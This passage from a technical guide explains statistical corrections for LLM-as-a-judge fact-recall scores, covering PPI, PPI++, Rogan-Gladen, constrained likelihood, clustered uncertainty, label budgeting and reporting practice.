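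Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The evaluator picks the λ that gives the estimate the lowest variance. When the judge is poor, that λ moves towards 0 and the estimate moves towards the human average. In the example, a λ of 0.6 would give an estimate of 0.47.

PPI also works directly with scores that include half credit. To handle half credit, the Rogan-Gladen approach needs a full table of how often the judge gives each label for each human label. Lee and colleagues describe this extension and warn that it needs enough labelled examples in every category. The TREC assessors used the "partial" label so rarely that a sample of 200 edited facts would contain only about 13 with that label.

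Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ does at least as well as PPI. They tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. They kept 10% of the votes (41 to 49 per pair of models), hid the rest, and estimated the overall win rate with the help of a judge. Over 1,000 random splits, the average width of the 90% intervals was 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen. In some cases, none of the intervals around the raw judge scores contained the true value.

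This is less of a success for PPI++ than it sounds, because the judges seem to have saved no labelling. About 45 votes without a judge would give an interval roughly 0.25 wide. The judges were weak at this task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and the true lead of 4.8 fell just outside the interval.

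PPI needs new labels for each system. Suppose an evaluator finds that GPT-4o, as the judge, scores a system with a true recall of 0.36 too low by 0.08, and reuses that figure for an improved system with a true recall of 0.60. With the TREC error rates, the judge would give the new system 0.42, and PPI would correct this only to about 0.51. The older Rogan-Gladen formula would return 0.60, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. Its advantage disappears if the new system also changes the judge's error rates, as happened between Fiedler's two models. For a comparison that matters, labelling some answers from each system is safer than reusing a correction from another system with either method.

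### Constrained maximum likelihood

With few labels, the judge's error rates are uncertain. If people find 20 facts in a set of responses and the judge credits 13 of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.75.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses such ranges to limit the judge's error rates. The method estimates three unknowns, which for fact recall would be the true recall, the judge's sensitivity and its false-credit rate. It finds the values that make all the observed human and judge labels most probable, considering only error rates within the ranges. By default, each range is a 75% credible interval calculated from the labelled sample, so the ranges narrow as people label more.

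One test estimated how often a small model misclassified toxic comments, and another estimated how often a chatbot gave unsafe answers. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++. A version that grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and fitted each group separately lowered it by up to 23% in the first test and over 30% in the second. These gains were largest when there were few labels.

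If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, reducing it by 9% is equivalent to adding about five labels to a set of 50, and reducing it by 30% is equivalent to adding about 21. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the grouping.

The constrained method introduces some bias. Shen and colleagues prove that if it fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, the bias remains however much data there is. In practice they set limits on the error rates from the data, which should cause less bias, but they use the same labels to set the limits and to fit the model, and their theory doesn't cover this. PPI++ is simpler and a reasonable default for fact recall, but the constrained method is worth trying when labels are very expensive.

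### Uncertainty over questions

Verdicts on the same answer tend to be correlated. If a search misses the right document, the answer may lack every fact in that document. The judge can also misread a whole answer or apply a looser standard throughout. A hundred verdicts on ten answers therefore provide less information than a hundred verdicts on a hundred answers.

Suppose people check 56 answers against 14 facts each, which makes 784 verdicts, and find a recall of 0.36. Treating the verdicts as independent gives a 95% margin of ±3.4 points. If verdicts within an answer have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is larger by this factor:

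1 + (facts per answer − 1) × correlation = 1 + 13 × 0.2 = 3.6

The 784 verdicts are then worth about 218 independent ones, and the margin is ±6.4 points.

The easiest way to avoid this mistake is to calculate one score per question and use only those scores. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. PPI suits this approach because it can treat each question's recall as a single number. The interval formula that Lee and colleagues give assumes independent verdicts, so applying it to individual facts would produce an interval that is too narrow.

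For corrections that have no simple formula, an evaluator can use the *bootstrap*. The evaluator draws questions at random with replacement, redoes the whole calculation on that sample, and repeats both steps thousands of times to see how much the result varies. Fiedler draws labelled and unlabelled items separately and, when comparing two models, keeps their answers to the same item together. For fact recall, each draw should take a whole question with all its facts.

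### How many answers people need to label

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning a study that combines human and judge scores. It depends on ρ², the squared correlation between them. If human scoring alone would need n* answers for the desired precision, and the judge scores N answers, the number that people still have to label is:

n = N ÷ (1 + (N ÷ n* − 1) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

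The table applies this to a system with 1,000 judged answers, again assuming that recall has a standard deviation of 0.25 between questions.

| ρ² | Labelled answers for ±5 points | Labelled answers for ±2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help from the judge) | 96 | 384 |
| 0.20 | 78 | 333 |
| 0.44 | 56 | 259 |
| 0.70 | 31 | 158 |

The value of 0.44 comes from GPT-4o's verdicts on the edited TREC facts. GPT-4o's correlation with the assessors on whole answers may be higher or lower. At 14 facts per answer, labelling 56 answers requires about 780 verdicts.

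However many answers the judge scores, n never falls below n* × (1 − ρ²), so a judge with a ρ² of 0.44 saves at most 44% of the human work. Arawjo considers a judge worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The accompanying software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels. Kim's formula uses an estimate of ρ² from a pilot study, and if that estimate is too high, the evaluator will label too few answers.

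A Rogan-Gladen correction usually needs more labels. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled items narrow the 95% interval to less than 0.1, but the corrected score there is zero, so the lower half of the interval is cut off. With the same judge and a true score of 0.5, their formula implies about 640 labels, while human scoring without a judge would need about 384.

The Rogan-Gladen method uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's errors and ignores what they show about recall itself. With GPT-4o's error rates from the edited TREC facts, its variance would therefore be about 28% higher than if the human labels were simply averaged. A judge that is equally accurate on present and absent facts must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat human scoring alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate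 enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The correction makes more sense when the labels already exist from earlier work.

Comparing two systems requires labelled answers from both, preferably to the same questions. The sample should be random. If people check only the facts that the judge credited, they can find those it credited wrongly but can't estimate how many it missed.

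### What a panel of judges adds

A panel's majority verdict has a sensitivity and a false-credit rate like any other judge's, and an evaluator can correct it in the same way. The panel is useful to the extent that it raises ρ², and the increase may be small because judges share many of their errors. If a panel raised ρ² from 0.44 to 0.50, the number of labelled answers needed for a margin of ±5 points would fall from 56 to 50. The panel would save money only if running four extra judges on 1,000 answers costs less than having someone label six more.

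Disagreement within a panel can also guide which items humans label. In one of Kim's examples, the judge predicts human scores well on half of the items (ρ² of 0.8) and poorly on the other half (0.3). The cheapest plan needs 33 labels from the easy half and 61 from the hard half. In Kim's calculations, such planning saved at most about 13% compared with sampling all items at the same rate, and barely 2% when the two groups were more alike.

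People still need to label some of the answers on which the judges agree. Ba and colleagues ranked the verdicts of a 17-judge panel on Chatbot Arena by estimated risk. The panel was wrong in 34% of all cases and in about 20% of the half with the lowest estimated risk. Accepting that half unchecked would leave its errors in the score.

### What to report

Few evaluations include enough information for a reader to make any of these corrections. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics at all. For a fact-recall score, a useful report would include:

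- the list of key facts, how it was produced, and whether every system faced the same list
- the complete prompts for extraction and for the coverage check, and how many facts the judge saw at once
- the judge's exact version, its settings and the dates of the runs
- the rule for partial support
- how well the judge agreed with people on the same data, how many answers they labelled, how the evaluator chose those answers, and how often two people agreed with each other
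- the sensitivity and false-credit rate for each system, with intervals
- the raw score next to the corrected one, with the method of correction and the sources of uncertainty that the interval covers

Published templates cover much of this reporting. *LLJ Cards* (2026) has fields for the judge's version and access date, the prompt's structure, how the final score is calculated and evidence that the scores are valid. It also has a field for plans to maintain or retire an evaluation that changes over time. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) separates judges that grade other models' output from those that label existing text. Neither is specific to fact recall, so an evaluator would have to add the fact list and the rule for partial support.

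For the system with 500 answers, the main result might read, "Strict recall was 0.40 as scored by the judge and 0.47 after correction with PPI++ (95% interval 0.42 to 0.53), based on 50 randomly chosen answers that people labelled." If a second system scored 0.50 with a similar interval, calling it better would require a direct comparison on the same questions. Fiedler recommends weakening the claim when the judge's error rates look bad, rather than searching for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

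A product that changes every month needs new human labels regularly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, in its setting, reliable conclusions require continued human sampling unless the judge is perfect. A better judge can reduce the human work, but even a very accurate one won't reproduce every human judgement.
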